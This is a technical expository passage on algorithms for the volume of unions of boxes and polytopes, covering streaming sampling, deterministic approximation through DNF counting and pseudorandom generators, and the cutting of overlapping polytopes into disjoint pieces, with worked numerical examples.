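These are worst-case figures, and real inputs may be much easier. If the boxes fall into only m classes, the volumes of the classes add up to at most mU, so m can replace 2(8 log n)^d. For a million boxes in three dimensions, (8 log n)^3 is about four million, while m is at most a million, so m is always the better bound. An implementation could be fast when most boxes have similar shapes, but Bringmann and colleagues report no experiments.

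### Pieces that arrive one at a time

In the streaming version of the problem, the pieces arrive in sequence, and the algorithm can't store them all or return to earlier ones. Kuldeep Meel, N. V. Vinodchandran and Sourav Chakraborty solved it in 2021 in *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model*. For each new piece, their method deletes the stored points that lie inside it and adds fresh ones from the piece, so that a point in several pieces doesn't get several chances to enter the sample. It halves the sampling rate p whenever the sample would exceed its size limit. Pepin, ttc and Alpona later used adapted versions of this method.

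For ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1/4, the limit is 6,309 points. In the example with three rectangles, each unit of area contains 10,000 grid points, so each rectangle contains 80,000. The table gives averages.

| New piece | Stored points deleted | Points added | Final rate p | Points stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5,000 | 1/16 | 5,000 |
| B | 1,250 | 2,500 | 1/32 | 4,375 |
| C | 1,562 | 2,500 | 1/32 | 5,313 |

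After the deletion for B, 3,750 points remain. Adding another 5,000 would exceed the limit, so the method halves both numbers. Multiplying the final 5,313 points by 32 gives about 170,000 grid points, or an area of 17.

The method works for Delphic sets, the paper's term for finite subsets of a universe Ω for which each of the three queries takes O(log |Ω|) time. Examples include boxes on a grid, the assignments that satisfy one AND of a DNF formula, and the pairs of option settings that one software test covers. For a program with 1,000 on/off options, each test covers 499,500 of the 1,998,000 possible pairs, and the size of the union over all tests measures how thorough the tests are.

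For n boxes on a grid with Δ positions per axis, the method stores O(d log Δ · log(n/δ)/ε²) bits, where δ is the permitted failure probability. The time per box has the same form, with a few more logarithmic factors. Over the whole stream, the method makes n/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound implies that even an algorithm that could revisit the pieces freely would save little on queries.

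Before 2021, no streaming method for boxes in more than one dimension had a proven running time that grew only linearly with the number of dimensions, d. Srikanta Tirthapura and David Woodruff claimed one in 2012 but later withdrew the claim. According to the 2021 paper, Tirthapura and Woodruff's method takes time polynomial in (log Δ)^d, where Δ is the number of positions per axis. With a million positions per axis and ten dimensions, (log Δ)^d is about 10^13. Bhore and colleagues still cite the method with a bound polynomial in d.

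Bhore and colleagues mention subtle inaccuracies in the 2021 method's proofs that their own proof avoids. In 2026 the original authors published a revision that corrects errors and adds a formal proof in Lean but leaves the main claims unchanged.

The same three researchers removed the dependence on the number of pieces in 2022, and a 2024 algorithm improved on their result. *Unlocking Fractional Moments in Delphic Set Streams* (Bal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2024 algorithm's memory and time per piece as O(log² |Ω|/ε²) each, up to smaller factors. The paper also shows how to estimate other totals that depend on the multiplicity, such as the integral of √k(x), when no point lies in too many pieces.

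The method keeps each point of each piece independently with probability 1 − α. A point with multiplicity k is then kept in at least one piece with probability 1 − α^k. For the three rectangles and α = 1/2, the kept points represent an area of 11/2 + 5 · 3/4 + 7/8 = 10.125 on average. Other values of α weight the multiplicities differently, and a suitable combination of these estimates gives the desired total. This proves that the approach is feasible, but it is not yet practical because the memory bound for √k(x) grows like ε^(−13).

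### Removing pieces again

Deletions are harder to handle than insertions because they can shrink the union. The sample may then become too small, and the algorithm needs new points from pieces inserted long ago. Bhore and colleagues solve this by storing a pointer to every piece.

The first case is a fixed collection from which pieces only disappear. The algorithm stores the multiplicity k(x) of each sampled point x. When a piece disappears, the algorithm subtracts 1 from k(x) at every sampled point in that piece and deletes the points that reach 0. For example, if we remove C from the three rectangles, the sampled points that only C covers are deleted, and the union's area falls from 17 to 14. When too few points remain, the algorithm raises the sampling rate and draws a new sample from all the remaining pieces. Resampling rarely happens more than O(log(n/ε)) times, because the union has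 to shrink substantially each time.

To allow insertions as well, the algorithm divides the pieces into groups of at most 1, 2, 4, 8, … pieces. A new piece merges with the smallest groups, much like a carry in binary addition. The groups can overlap, so their volumes don't add up to U. The algorithm therefore applies the first-piece rule to groups. For each sampled point, it records how many pieces from smaller groups contain the point, and it counts only the points where this number is 0.

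The paper gives the following bounds, where n is the number of operations. The last row omits logarithmic factors and applies only in a fixed dimension.

| Changes allowed | Time per change | Time per estimate | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | log^5(n/ε)/ε² | log^4 n/ε² | n + log^4 n/ε² |
| Insertions, with estimates for the most recent pieces | log²(n/ε)/ε² | log n/ε² | log M · log n/ε² |
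| Insertions and deletions of convex bodies | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

In the second row, M is the ratio of the largest piece's volume to the smallest's. The algorithm keeps samples at several rates and labels each point with the time it was drawn. Every new piece replaces the stored points inside it, so a point's label is also the last time a piece covered it. To estimate the volume of the union of all pieces since time s, the algorithm takes the densest sample that still reaches back to s and counts the points labeled s or later.

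For convex bodies, the algorithm fixes a random subset of a fine grid in advance, using a hash function so that it doesn't have to store the subset. Inserting a body adds the chosen grid points inside it, and deleting the body subtracts the same points. To find them, the algorithm encloses the body in a rotated box, lists the chosen points in the box by integer programming and discards those outside the body. The proof guarantees only that the box's volume is at most (12d⁴)^d times the body's. In three dimensions this factor is about 900 million, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

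### Polytopes with few facet directions

Boxes are polytopes whose facets (flat sides) have only d directions. Neither Bringmann and colleagues nor Bhore and colleagues prove that the saving for boxes extends to polytopes whose facets share a slightly larger set of D directions, though it would be useful to know whether it does. For D = d, the pieces are parallelepipeds, which a linear map turns into boxes.

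The search structure also works for larger D. If the fixed directions are c_1, …, c_D, each polytope consists of the points x for which c_1·x, …, c_D·x lie in D given intervals. Testing whether x lies in any of the polytopes is therefore the same as testing whether the point (c_1·x, …, c_D·x) lies in any of n boxes in D dimensions, which takes O(log^(D+1) n) steps. The grid and the bound on overlaps would need new proofs, since Bringmann and colleagues establish them only for boxes.

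In the known results for more general bodies, n is still multiplied by a power of 1/ε. The streaming algorithm takes about n/ε² steps to process n convex bodies in a fixed dimension, up to logarithmic factors. For fat bodies, which are about equally wide in all directions, Bhore and colleagues suggest replacing each body with O(1/ε^d) small cubes, or about n/ε^d in total.

This replacement doesn't work for thin bodies. It isn't even clear how much the volume of their union grows when each body expands by a factor of 1 + ε. Bhore and colleagues relate this question to the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a unit line segment in every direction. Polytopes with D facet directions have at most C(D, d − 1) edge directions, so this difficulty may not arise for them.

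## Approximation without randomness

A deterministic algorithm's error bound has to hold for every input, and when the dimension is part of the input, the bounds we can prove are much weaker than those for sampling. The volumes V_i of the n individual boxes determine the volume U of their union to within a factor of n, because max V_i ≤ U ≤ S_1, where S_1 is the sum of the V_i. Returning √(max V_i · S_1) limits the error to a factor of √n in either direction. Knowing the volumes of all intersections of up to m boxes helps little when m is small, since by Linial and Nisan's result for arbitrary sets, they can still leave U uncertain by a factor of order n/m².

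Bringmann and Friedrich left open whether a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the volume of a union of boxes to within any constant factor C. A deterministic algorithm can do this in slightly more than polynomial time, but none of the results below settles the original question.

A polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the volume U within one constant factor would give such an algorithm for every constant factor above 1. The product of the union with itself is a union of n² boxes in 2d dimensions, and its volume is U². The three rectangles, for example, give nine four-dimensional boxes whose union has volume 17² = 289. An estimate of U² within a factor C gives an estimate of U within a factor √C, and the product of k copies gives a factor of C^(1/k). For C = 2, seven copies reduce the factor to 1.104, although 100 boxes then become 10^14. The number of boxes, n^k,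 is still polynomial in n for fixed k.

### Deterministic counting for DNF formulas

The clause-to-box construction turns the number of satisfying assignments of a monotone DNF formula into the volume of a union of boxes. An algorithm that approximates this volume to within a constant factor would therefore approximate the number of assignments to within the same factor.

The fastest deterministic DNF counters below estimate, with an additive error of at most ε, the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Michael Luby and Boban Veličković published one in 1991. In *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm* (2012), Gopalan, Meka and Reingold describe theirs as the first progress in nearly two decades. In the table, N is the size of the formula, and Õ hides logarithmic factors of the expression in brackets.

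| Method | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Luby and Veličković | Additive, for any fixed ε | N^(exp(O(√(log log N)))) |
| Gopalan and colleagues | Additive, for ε down to 1/(log N)^c with any fixed c | N^(Õ(log log N)) |
| Trying all seeds of a 2010 generator by De and colleagues | Additive, for ε down to 1/N^c, and therefore also relative | N^(O(log N)) |

For N = 1,000, log N is about 10 and log log N is about 3.3, but hidden constants multiply these exponents. We therefore can't predict from the table how fast a program would run.

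The step from additive to relative error goes back to Karp, Luby and Madras, and it works for boxes too. Let p_i be the share of piece i that no earlier piece covers. Then

U = V_1p_1 + V_2p_2 + … + V_np_n.

For the three rectangles, p is 1 for A, 6/8 for B and 3/8 for C, so the sum is 8 + 6 + 3 = 17. Each p_i is one minus the fraction of piece i's volume that a union of boxes covers, so an additive approximation can estimate it. If every estimate is off by at most ε/n, the sum is off by at most (ε/n)·S_1, which is at most εU.

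Relative approximation is slow because each p_i must be estimated very accurately. With 1,000 pieces, an error of 0.01 in each p_i could put the estimate off by 10U. Gopalan and colleagues' full time bound has log(1/ε) in the exponent, so replacing ε with ε/n raises the time to N^(Õ(log N)). But if no point lies in more than K pieces, S_1 is at most KU, and an error of ε/K in each p_i is enough. Their algorithm then gives a relative approximation in N^(Õ(log log N)) steps, provided K and 1/ε are at most a power of log N.

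Additive estimates can also guide a search for a satisfying assignment of a CNF formula, which corresponds to a point that no box covers. We fix one variable at a time and choose the value with the larger estimated share of solutions. Each choice can lose up to twice the estimation error, so with d variables the error must be well below 1/d, and the counter is slow at that accuracy. Servedio and Tan (2018), in *Deterministic search for CNF satisfying assignments in almost polynomial time*, avoid this loss by relating search to counting differently. If at least a 1/(log N)^c fraction of assignments satisfy the formula, their algorithm finds one in N^(Õ((log log N)²)) steps.

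### Replacing many ANDs with a few

Gopalan and colleagues' main tool is sparsification, which replaces a large formula with two small ones. The first is true only when the original is true, and the second is true whenever the original is. The fractions of assignments that satisfy them are therefore lower and upper bounds on the fraction that satisfies the original.

The width w of a formula is the largest number of variables in any of its ANDs. We can keep w below about log(n/ε) by first deleting all wider ANDs. Each of these is true for less than an ε/n fraction of assignments, so deleting them all changes the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula by less than ε.

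The next step looks for a sunflower among the ANDs. Here this means k ANDs that have some variables in common, the core, and otherwise use different variables, the petals. An example is

(x_1 AND x_2) OR (x_1 AND x_3) OR … OR (x_1 AND x_11),

with the core x_1 and ten petals. When x_1 is true, a random assignment makes all ten petals false with probability 1/1,024. The ten ANDs together are therefore almost the same as x_1 alone. As a box, this core contains all ten pieces, whereas the core of the geometric sunflowers in an earlier section lay inside every piece.

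For the simplest case, a formula without NOTs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set k = 2^w ln(n/ε), rounded up, and find a sunflower of k ANDs. By a lemma of Erdős and Rado, one exists whenever there are more than w!(k − 1)^w ANDs.
2. For the upper formula, replace the k ANDs with their core. The result differs from the original only where the core holds and every petal fails, which has probability at most (1 − 2^(−w))^k ≤ ε/n.
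3. For the lower formula, delete one of the k ANDs instead. This matters only where the deleted AND holds and the other k − 1 fail, which is similarly rare.
4. Repeat until too few ANDs remain for the lemma to guarantee a sunflower. There are at most n rounds, so the total error is at most ε.

For 100,000 ANDs of two variables each and ε = 0.01, k is 65. The procedure can continue until at most 2 · 64² = 8,192 ANDs remain.

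This first bound grows like 2^(w²). Gopalan and colleagues improve it with Benjamin Rossman's quasi-sunflowers, whose petals may share variables as long as a random assignment satisfies at least one petal with high probability. This reduces the number of ANDs to (w log(1/ε))^(O(w)), however many there were at the start. The procedure also works for formulas with NOTs if each round uses only ANDs in which no variable appears both with and without a NOT.

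Sparsification helps only when the width is very small. For w = 10 and an error of 10^−7 per round, Rossman's lemma guarantees a quasi-sunflower only if the formula has more than about 4 × 10^25 ANDs. The counting algorithm therefore first uses a method by Luby and Veličković to reduce the problem to formulas of width O(log log N).

It then estimates the share of satisfying assignments for these narrow formulas from a small fixed set of assignments. If the set gives nearly the right share for both the lower and the upper formula, it must also do so for the original, whose share lies between theirs. A set designed for formulas with a few ANDs therefore works for formulas with any number of them.

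### One set of points for every box

The same idea applies to geometry, where we want a small fixed set of points such that the fraction of them in any box is close to the box's share of the domain's volume. Dividing each axis of the domain into Δ positions gives Δ^d cells. A combinatorial rectangle is a product A_1 × … × A_d, where each A_i is any set of positions on axis i. Boxes are the special case in which each A_i is an interval.

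Random sampling shows that small sets of this kind exist. With ten positions per axis and ten dimensions, there are 10^10 cells and 55^10, or about 2.5 × 10^17, boxes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of M random points that fall in a given box differs from the box's share of the cells by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Mε²). For ε = 0.01 and slightly more than 204,000 points, these probabilities sum to less than 1 over all boxes. At least one choice of points must therefore be accurate to within 0.01 for every box.

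The difficulty is constructing such a set without checking all the boxes. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, the seed, into a point. The set consists of its outputs over all seeds, so a seed of s bits gives 2^s points. According to *Randomness-Efficient Rumor Spreading* (2013), a seed of O(log Δ + log d + log(1/ε)) bits suffices in principle, which gives polynomially many points.

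Explicit generators come close to this. *Better Pseudorandom Generators from Milder Pseudorandom Restrictions* (2012) reduced the seed length from O(log d + log Δ + log^(3/2)(1/ε)) to a bound that is optimal up to smaller logarithmic factors, which Gopalan and Yehudayoff later improved. For a grid with Δd = N and an error of 1/N, their set has N^(O(log log N)) points. In *Explicit Min-wise Hash Families with Optimal Size*, Chen, Huang and Li (2025) still call this the best known result for such small errors and describe constructing a polynomial-size set as a big open problem.

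### Right for each box, wrong for the union

A set of points that estimates the volume of every box accurately can still be completely wrong for a union of boxes. For example, the share of the 100 points 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995 that fall in any interval between 0 and 1 is within 0.01 of the interval's length. The 101 open intervals between neighbouring points and at the two ends have a total length of 1 but contain none of the points, so the estimate for their union is 0. The points underestimate each interval's length by at most 0.01, and these errors add up to 1.

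For n disjoint boxes, the total error is at most nε, but then we don't need the points because we can add the boxes' volumes. For overlapping boxes, the errors can add up over the terms of inclusion–exclusion until the estimate is useless.

Requiring exact proportions for the larger boxes doesn't solve the problem either. The 512 ten-bit strings with an even number of ones are a counterexample. Any nine of their bits take all 2^9 combinations equally often, so every AND of at most nine variables, with or without NOTs, holds for exactly the right share of these strings. An AND of all ten variables holds for either none or 1/512 of them, while the correct share is 1/1,024. But an OR of 512 such ANDs can describe all strings with an odd number of ones, which are half of all ten-bit strings and are all missing from this set.

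More independence repairs this failure. Louay Bazzi proved that a set gives nearly the right share for every DNF formula of width w if all groups of about w² bits take every combination equally often. In *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds*, Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2026) cite a result that near-equality is not enough for some formulas whose width is only a power of log N, even if the probability of each combination on small groups of bits is correct to within a small relative error. They also prove that any large enough monotone formula contains a sunflower whose petals rarely all fail, even for some distributions that are only approximately independent on O(w) bits. This suggests to them that sunflowers may be easier to handle than general DNF formulas.

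### Boxes in slightly more than polynomial time

For unions of boxes, we need point sets that contain the right share of satisfying points for formulas with one more level than DNF. To estimate p_i, we stretch piece i to the unit cube and round the sides of the earlier boxes to multiples of 2^(−b). Rounding each of the up to 2dn sides changes the volume of the union by at most 2^(−b), so O(log(dn/ε)) binary digits per coordinate are enough. For 1,000 boxes in ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, 29 digits keep the total rounding error below ε/(2n).

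Whether a coordinate lies in a given interval depends only on its b digits, so a CNF formula of polynomial size can express this condition. A box is an AND of d such conditions, and the union is an OR of boxes, so the whole formula is an OR of ANDs of ORs. Noam Nisan's 1991 generator works for formulas with any fixed number of alternating AND and OR levels, and its seed length is polylogarithmic in the ratio of the formula's size to the error.

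Trying all the seeds therefore gives a deterministic approximation of the union's volume, to within any chosen relative error ε, in 2^((log(nd/ε))^c) steps for some constant c. This running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n or 2^d. The result answers a weaker version of Bringmann and Friedrich's question, although the algorithm would be far too slow to run.

### If randomness gives no essential speed-up

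There is a general reason to expect a polynomial-time algorithm as well. It concerns promise problems, which are yes-or-no questions where the input is guaranteed to have some property. On inputs without the property, any answer is acceptable. The argument has three premises:

1. If a randomized polynomial-time algorithm solves a promise problem with error probability at most 1/3, then some deterministic polynomial-time algorithm also solves it.
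2. The input is explicit, so the algorithm can read a complete description of the pieces.
3. The volume of the union has an FPRAS.

Suppose we know that either U ≤ t or U ≥ (1 + ε)t for a threshold t, and we want to decide which holds. We can do this correctly with probability at least 3/4 by running an FPRAS with accuracy ε/4 and comparing its estimate with (1 + ε/2)t. By the first premise, a deterministic algorithm can also decide which holds.

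We then use thresholds that increase by a factor of 1 + ε, from just below max V_i to S_1. The answer is "large" at the first and "small" at the last, so a binary search finds neighbouring thresholds t and (1 + ε)t where it changes from "large" to "small". Since "large" at t rules out U ≤ t and "small" at (1 + ε)t rules out U ≥ (1 + ε)²t, U must lie between t and (1 + ε)²t, even if the promise failed at one of the thresholds. For 1,000 boxes and ε = 0.01, there are about 700 thresholds, so the search needs about ten answers.

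The promise that U does not lie between t and (1 + ε)t is essential, because in that range the FPRAS may give either answer with probability 1/2. The claim P = BPP concerns ordinary yes-or-no problems, which have no such promise, so it doesn't directly apply.

The second premise holds by definition, and the third holds for listed boxes and polytopes, but the first is unproven. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that the first follows if some problem solvable in exponential time requires Boolean circuits of exponential size. Many complexity theorists believe that such a problem exists. Under this assumption, the argument shows that an algorithm exists but does not provide a practical one. Still, it makes a positive answer to the constant-factor question more likely than a negative one. A proof that the approximation is NP-hard would also have major consequences, because the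 FPRAS would then solve every problem in NP in randomized polynomial time.

### Bodies behind membership queries

The argument doesn't cover convex bodies that an algorithm can explore only through membership queries, because the second premise fails for them. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved an unconditional limit for such bodies in 1987. As Bringmann and Friedrich report it, no deterministic algorithm can approximate the volume in polynomial time to within a factor of (c·d/log d)^d, for some constant c.

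An earlier argument by György Elekes gives a weaker bound but shows why deterministic approximation fails. Suppose that queries return "inside" for points in the unit ball and "outside" for all others. After q queries, the body could be the whole ball or only the convex hull of the queried points inside it. Every point of this hull lies in a ball whose diameter is the segment from the centre to one of those queried points. These smaller balls have radius at most 1/2, so the hull fills at most q/2^d of the unit ball's volume. In 100 dimensions, a million queries leave two possible volumes that differ by a factor of more than 10^24.

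A deterministic algorithm must give the same answer for both bodies, since it makes the same queries and receives the same replies. This argument doesn't apply to a randomized algorithm, because its queries depend on coin tosses made after the hull is fixed.

When boxes and polytopes are given explicitly, an algorithm can read their coordinates or inequalities and doesn't have to infer their shape from queries. Bringmann and Friedrich are therefore too pessimistic about these inputs when they conclude from the barrier that a deterministic approximation for unions seems implausible.

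### What certainty is worth

Suppose a verifier has to decide whether a union fills at most 5% of its domain. A guaranteed upper bound of 4% proves that it does, and a guaranteed lower bound of 6% proves that it doesn't. A decision based on a random estimate has a failure probability δ.

Running time grows slowly as δ shrinks. The running times that Burkhardt and colleagues compare for randomized DNF counting are proportional to log(1/δ)/ε², up to smaller factors, so going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 10^−9 takes about seven times as long. A verifier who makes 1,000 decisions and wants a 95% chance that all are right needs δ = 0.00005 for each, which takes about 3.3 times as long as δ = 0.05.

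Exact sampling is easy for boxes, so such a small failure probability is hardly a practical concern. For polytopes, δ describes the real risk only if the random walks are long enough, and programs such as ttc stop them well before the proven length. A deterministic bound doesn't depend on the length of a random walk, and it can come with evidence that others can check. For example, a list of M disjoint boxes, each inside one of the pieces, proves that U is at least their total volume. Checking that the boxes are disjoint by comparing every pair takes about M²d steps.

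## Cutting overlapping polytopes into disjoint ones

A list of disjoint boxes that fills the whole union, not just part of it, gives the volume U exactly. To make such a list for the polytopes P_1, …, P_n, we keep from each one only the part that no earlier one covers:

union = P_1 ∪ (P_2 \ P_1) ∪ (P_3 \ (P_1 ∪ P_2)) ∪ …

Here P \ Q is the set of points in P that lie outside Q. Every covered point belongs to exactly one of these sets, the one for the first polytope that contains it, so their volumes add up to U. Sampling with the first-piece indicator uses this same decomposition without building it. Building it takes more work because removing part of a polytope usually leaves a nonconvex set, which we have to write as several polytopes.

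### Subtracting one polytope from another

Let Q be the set of points that satisfy m linear inequalities. Every point of P \ Q violates at least one of them, so we can group these points by the first inequality they violate. The j-th part consists of the points of P that satisfy the first j − 1 inequalities and violate the j-th. The parts are disjoint, and each is convex because it is defined by linear inequalities. Subtracting Q from P leaves at most m convex pieces, or at most 2d if Q is a box.

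For example, take the square [0,3]×[0,3] and subtract the triangle defined by x_1 ≥ 1, x_2 ≥ 1 and x_1 + x_2 ≤ 3.

- The points with x_1 < 1 form a rectangle of area 3.
- The points with x_1 ≥ 1 and x_2 < 1 form a rectangle of area 2.
- The points with x_1 ≥ 1, x_2 ≥ 1 and x_1 + x_2 > 3 form a pentagon of area 3.5, the same one as in the tiny network of the first section.

The total is 8.5, which is the square's area of 9 minus the triangle's area of 0.5.

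If an inequality of Q holds everywhere in P, the part of P that violates it is empty. This happens twice when we subtract A = [0,4]×[0,2] from B = [2,6]×[1,3], because B has no points to the left of A or below it. Two boxes remain, one to the right of A and one above it. We then subtract B from C = [3,5]×[0,4], which leaves a box below B and a box above it. Subtracting A narrows the lower box and doesn't change the upper one.

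| Disjoint box | Taken from | Area |
|---|---|---|
| [0,4]×[0,2] | A | 8 |
| [4,6]×[1,3] | B | 4 |
| [2,4]×[2,3] | B | 2 |
| [4,5]×[0,1] | C | 1 |
| [3,5]×[3,4] | C | 2 |
| Total | | 17 |

The order of subtraction affects the number of pieces. If we subtract A from C before subtracting B, and use the inequality x_1 ≤ 4 before x_2 ≤ 2, the first step leaves [4,5]×[0,4] and [3,4]×[2,4]. Subtracting B then cuts the first box in two and shortens the second, so C contributes three boxes, each of area 1, instead of two boxes.

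### The search used in control engineering

Control engineers need this operation because some controllers store a separate formula for each of many polytopes of system states. To compute such a controller, a program has to find the states that no polytope covers yet. Alberto Bemporad and colleagues used the facet-by-facet cut for this purpose in 2002. Baotić (2009), in *Polytopic Computations in Constrained Optimal Control*, describes a recursive algorithm that subtracts a whole list Q_1, …, Q_N from a polytope P:

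1. Skip every Q_k at the front of the list whose interior doesn't meet that of P. If none is left, return P as a finished piece.
2. Take the first remaining Q_k and go through its inequalities in order. For each one, check whether some point of P violates it.
3. If so, split off the part of P that violates it, and apply the whole procedure to this part with the list Q_(k+1), …, Q_N.
4. Restrict P to the points that satisfy the inequality, and continue with the next one.

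After the last inequality, the rest of P lies inside Q_k, and the algorithm drops it. The finished pieces never overlap, even if the Q_k overlap each other.

Each check is a linear program, so it takes polynomial time. The checks let the algorithm abandon an empty branch as soon as it appears. The first step isn't needed for correctness, but it saves work and avoids useless cuts. Without it, the algorithm would split the box [3,5]×[3,4] at x_1 = 4 while subtracting A, even though the box and A don't touch.

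The search is depth-first, meaning it finishes one branch before starting the next. If we need only U, we can measure each piece when it is finished and then discard it, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the number of pieces.

The Multi-Parametric Toolbox for MATLAB, which Baotić developed with Michal Kvasnica and Pascal Grieder, contains an implementation. TuLiP's *Source code for polytope.polytope* lists this Python library's region-difference function among those taken from the toolbox.

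For general polytopes, we still have to measure the finished pieces. Every cut adds an inequality, so a finished piece can inherit inequalities from many of the Q_k. We can remove the redundant ones by solving one linear program per inequality. In two or three dimensions, we can then divide the piece into triangles or tetrahedra and add up their volumes, but in high dimension measuring even one piece is #P-hard.

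### How many pieces there can be

Subtracting a polytope defined by m inequalities can replace each piece with as many as m pieces, so a first bound on the number of pieces left from P is the product of the numbers of inequalities of the subtracted polytopes. For 50 polytopes with six facets each, this bound is 6^50, or about 10^39.

Baotić gets a much better bound by counting cells. Extend all the facets to full hyperplanes, M in total. These hyperplanes cut space into cells, and every finished piece is made up of whole cells (restricted to P). The pieces are disjoint, so there can't be more pieces than cells. By a formula that Robert Buck published in 1943, M hyperplanes in d dimensions form at most

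C(M,0) + C(M,1) + … + C(M,d)

cells, which is of order M^d/d! for fixed d. For the 50 polytopes in three dimensions, M = 300 and the bound is about 4.5 million. The whole search solves at most on the order of M^(d+1)/d! linear programs.

The bound on the number of pieces can be improved for small inputs, although Baotić writes that it can't be. For example, the three lines through the sides of a triangle form seven cells, but subtracting the triangle leaves at most three pieces.

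For large inputs in a fixed dimension, the order M^d is correct. In the earlier example, 500 horizontal and 500 vertical strips lie across a square. Wherever two strips cross, the later one in the list loses the overlap and is split into one more piece. There are 250,000 crossings, so the result is 1,000 + 250,000 = 251,000 disjoint rectangles, regardless of how the strips are ordered. Bentley's sweep avoids this work because it never lists the rectangles.

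If the whole square is added at the start of the list, it covers all the strips and the result is a single piece. Adding it at the end gives 502,001 pieces, because the strips have already produced 251,000 and the square adds one for each of the 251,001 holes. No method of cutting could fill the holes with fewer pieces, since a convex piece can't reach from one hole into another. Taking large polytopes first is therefore a sensible rule, although it doesn't always help, as with the strips alone.

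Convex pieces can also leave only a limited number of holes. *Solving Linear Programming with Constraints Unknown* (2013) cites a theorem by Kovalev that the complement of n convex sets in d dimensions has at most C(n,0) + … + C(n,d) separate parts. For 1,000 sets in the plane, this is 500,501, about twice the number that the strips leave. The bound doesn't depend on the number of facets, but a single part may still have to be cut into many convex pieces.

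Building the cells directly is simpler than the search. The algorithm in *On Nieuwland Numbers and Polar Duality* (2026) starts with the whole space and splits every region by one hyperplane after another, keeping only the parts with a nonempty interior. *Polyhedra Circuits and Their Applications* (2018) proves that any region built from polyhedra through unions and intersections consists of whole cells, so its volume is the sum of their volumes. For the three rectangles, the union contains 15 cells, compared with the five boxes above, because the search cuts a piece along a facet only where necessary.

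### Measured counts and times

In Baotić's planar example, the search subtracts three polygons from a fourth. Eight of their sides cut the fourth polygon. The product bound is 18 pieces and the cell bound is 37, but only four pieces remain.

Baotić's timings are for a related problem, checking whether a list of polytopes covers P completely. The same search works here and can stop at the first uncovered piece. In one set of tests, random hyperplanes cut a cube in 2 to 12 dimensions into up to 500 polytopes. These polytopes always cover the cube, so the search never stopped early. The running time grew roughly with the square of the number of polytopes, so doubling that number made the search take about four times as long. The worst-case bound grows much faster with the number of inequalities. In twelve dimensions, doubling that number multiplies the bound by more than 8,000.

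The competing method in these tests was mixed-integer programming, which extends linear programming by requiring some variables to be whole numbers. It gave no answer within 24 hours on most instances.

The polytopes in this test didn't overlap, so we probably can't infer much from the result about inputs that cross as heavily as the strips. Overlap can produce many pieces in practice too, as when Shaw and colleagues' set of 7 overlapping polytopes became 20,595 disjoint ones. In high dimension, no such search can work well on every input unless P = NP, because the covering question is as hard as CNF satisfiability.

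### Shared faces and slivers

When we cut a piece at x_1 = 4, one side satisfies x_1 ≤ 4 and the other x_1 > 4. The second side lacks part of its boundary, so it isn't a polytope. Baotić's algorithm and the toolbox replace > with ≥, so neighbouring pieces share a face. This doesn't change the total volume, because a face has zero volume.

The search still has to recognize and discard flat sets. The squares [0,1]×[0,1] and [1,2]×[0,1] share an edge, so their combined inequalities have solutions. A program that treated this edge as a real overlap would make needless cuts and might carry pieces of zero volume through the rest of the search.

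A linear program can detect flat sets by finding the largest ball in a polytope. For inequalities c_i·x ≤ b_i, it maximizes the radius R subject to

c_i·x + |c_i|R ≤ b_i for every i,

where x is the centre of the ball and |c_i| is the length of the vector c_i. If the largest R is positive, the polytope has positive volume. If it is zero, the polytope is flat, and if it is negative, the polytope is empty. For intervals the test is simpler. As JuliaReach's *Set difference* explains, removing one interval from another leaves a left and a right remainder, and the program checks each for zero length.

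Rounding makes it hard to tell flat sets from full-dimensional ones. Suppose that two boxes both end at x_1 = 1/3, but the input gives this value as 0.3333333 for the first and 0.3333334 for the second. Subtracting the first from the second can then leave a sliver of width 10^−7 that shouldn't exist. Its volume is negligible, but the search still cuts it with every later polytope that intersects it, so slivers can multiply.

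The usual remedy is to discard every piece whose largest ball has a radius below a tolerance such as 10^−6. Discarding one sliver hardly changes the total volume, but discarding many can. If cuts divided a square of side 10 into six million equal strips, each strip would have a radius of less than 10^−6, and the program would report an area of zero. Real inputs can also contain thin regions that belong there, such as those Shaw and colleagues found in SMT-LIB.

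Exact fractions avoid the problem, but arithmetic with them is slower and the numbers keep getting longer. If we keep the tolerance, we can bound the error by adding up upper bounds on the volumes of the discarded pieces. The true total is at least the volume of the kept pieces and exceeds it by at most this sum.

### Disjoint terms for Boolean formulas

The same procedure turns a DNF formula into one whose ANDs never hold together. For (x_1 AND x_2) OR (x_2 AND x_3), we keep the first AND and restrict the second to the assignments that violate the first:

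(x_1 AND x_2) OR (NOT x_1 AND x_2 AND x_3).

The first AND holds for two assignments and the second for one, so the count is 3, with no correction for overlap. *Expressivity of Contradiction Graphs* (2026) states that the boxes of two ANDs are disjoint exactly when the ANDs conflict, meaning that some variable occurs with NOT in one and without it in the other.

Some formulas can be rewritten without growing at all. The condition "at least two of x_1, x_2 and x_3 are true" is the OR of x_1 AND x_2, x_1 AND x_3, and x_2 AND x_3. Its disjoint form also has three ANDs:

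- x_1 AND x_2
- x_1 AND NOT x_2 AND x_3
- NOT x_1 AND x_2 AND x_3

A formula is shellable if its ANDs can be ordered so that subtracting the earlier ones from each AND leaves a single AND. Reliability engineers use this property to compute the probability that a system works. *Disjoint Products and Efficient Computation of Reliability* shows that computing this probability is NP-hard in general, but that quickly computed upper and lower bounds coincide for threshold systems, such as the one above, and for matroids. According to *Boolean normal forms, shellability, and reliability computations* (2000), few classes of DNF formulas are known to allow efficient conversion into disjoint ANDs.

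In general the disjoint form can be exponentially larger. Consider

(x_1 AND y_1) OR (x_2 AND y_2) OR … OR (x_n AND y_n).

Subtracting an earlier pair splits each part in two, one where x_i is false and one where x_i is true and y_i is false. The k-th AND therefore splits into 2^(k−1) parts, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 parts.

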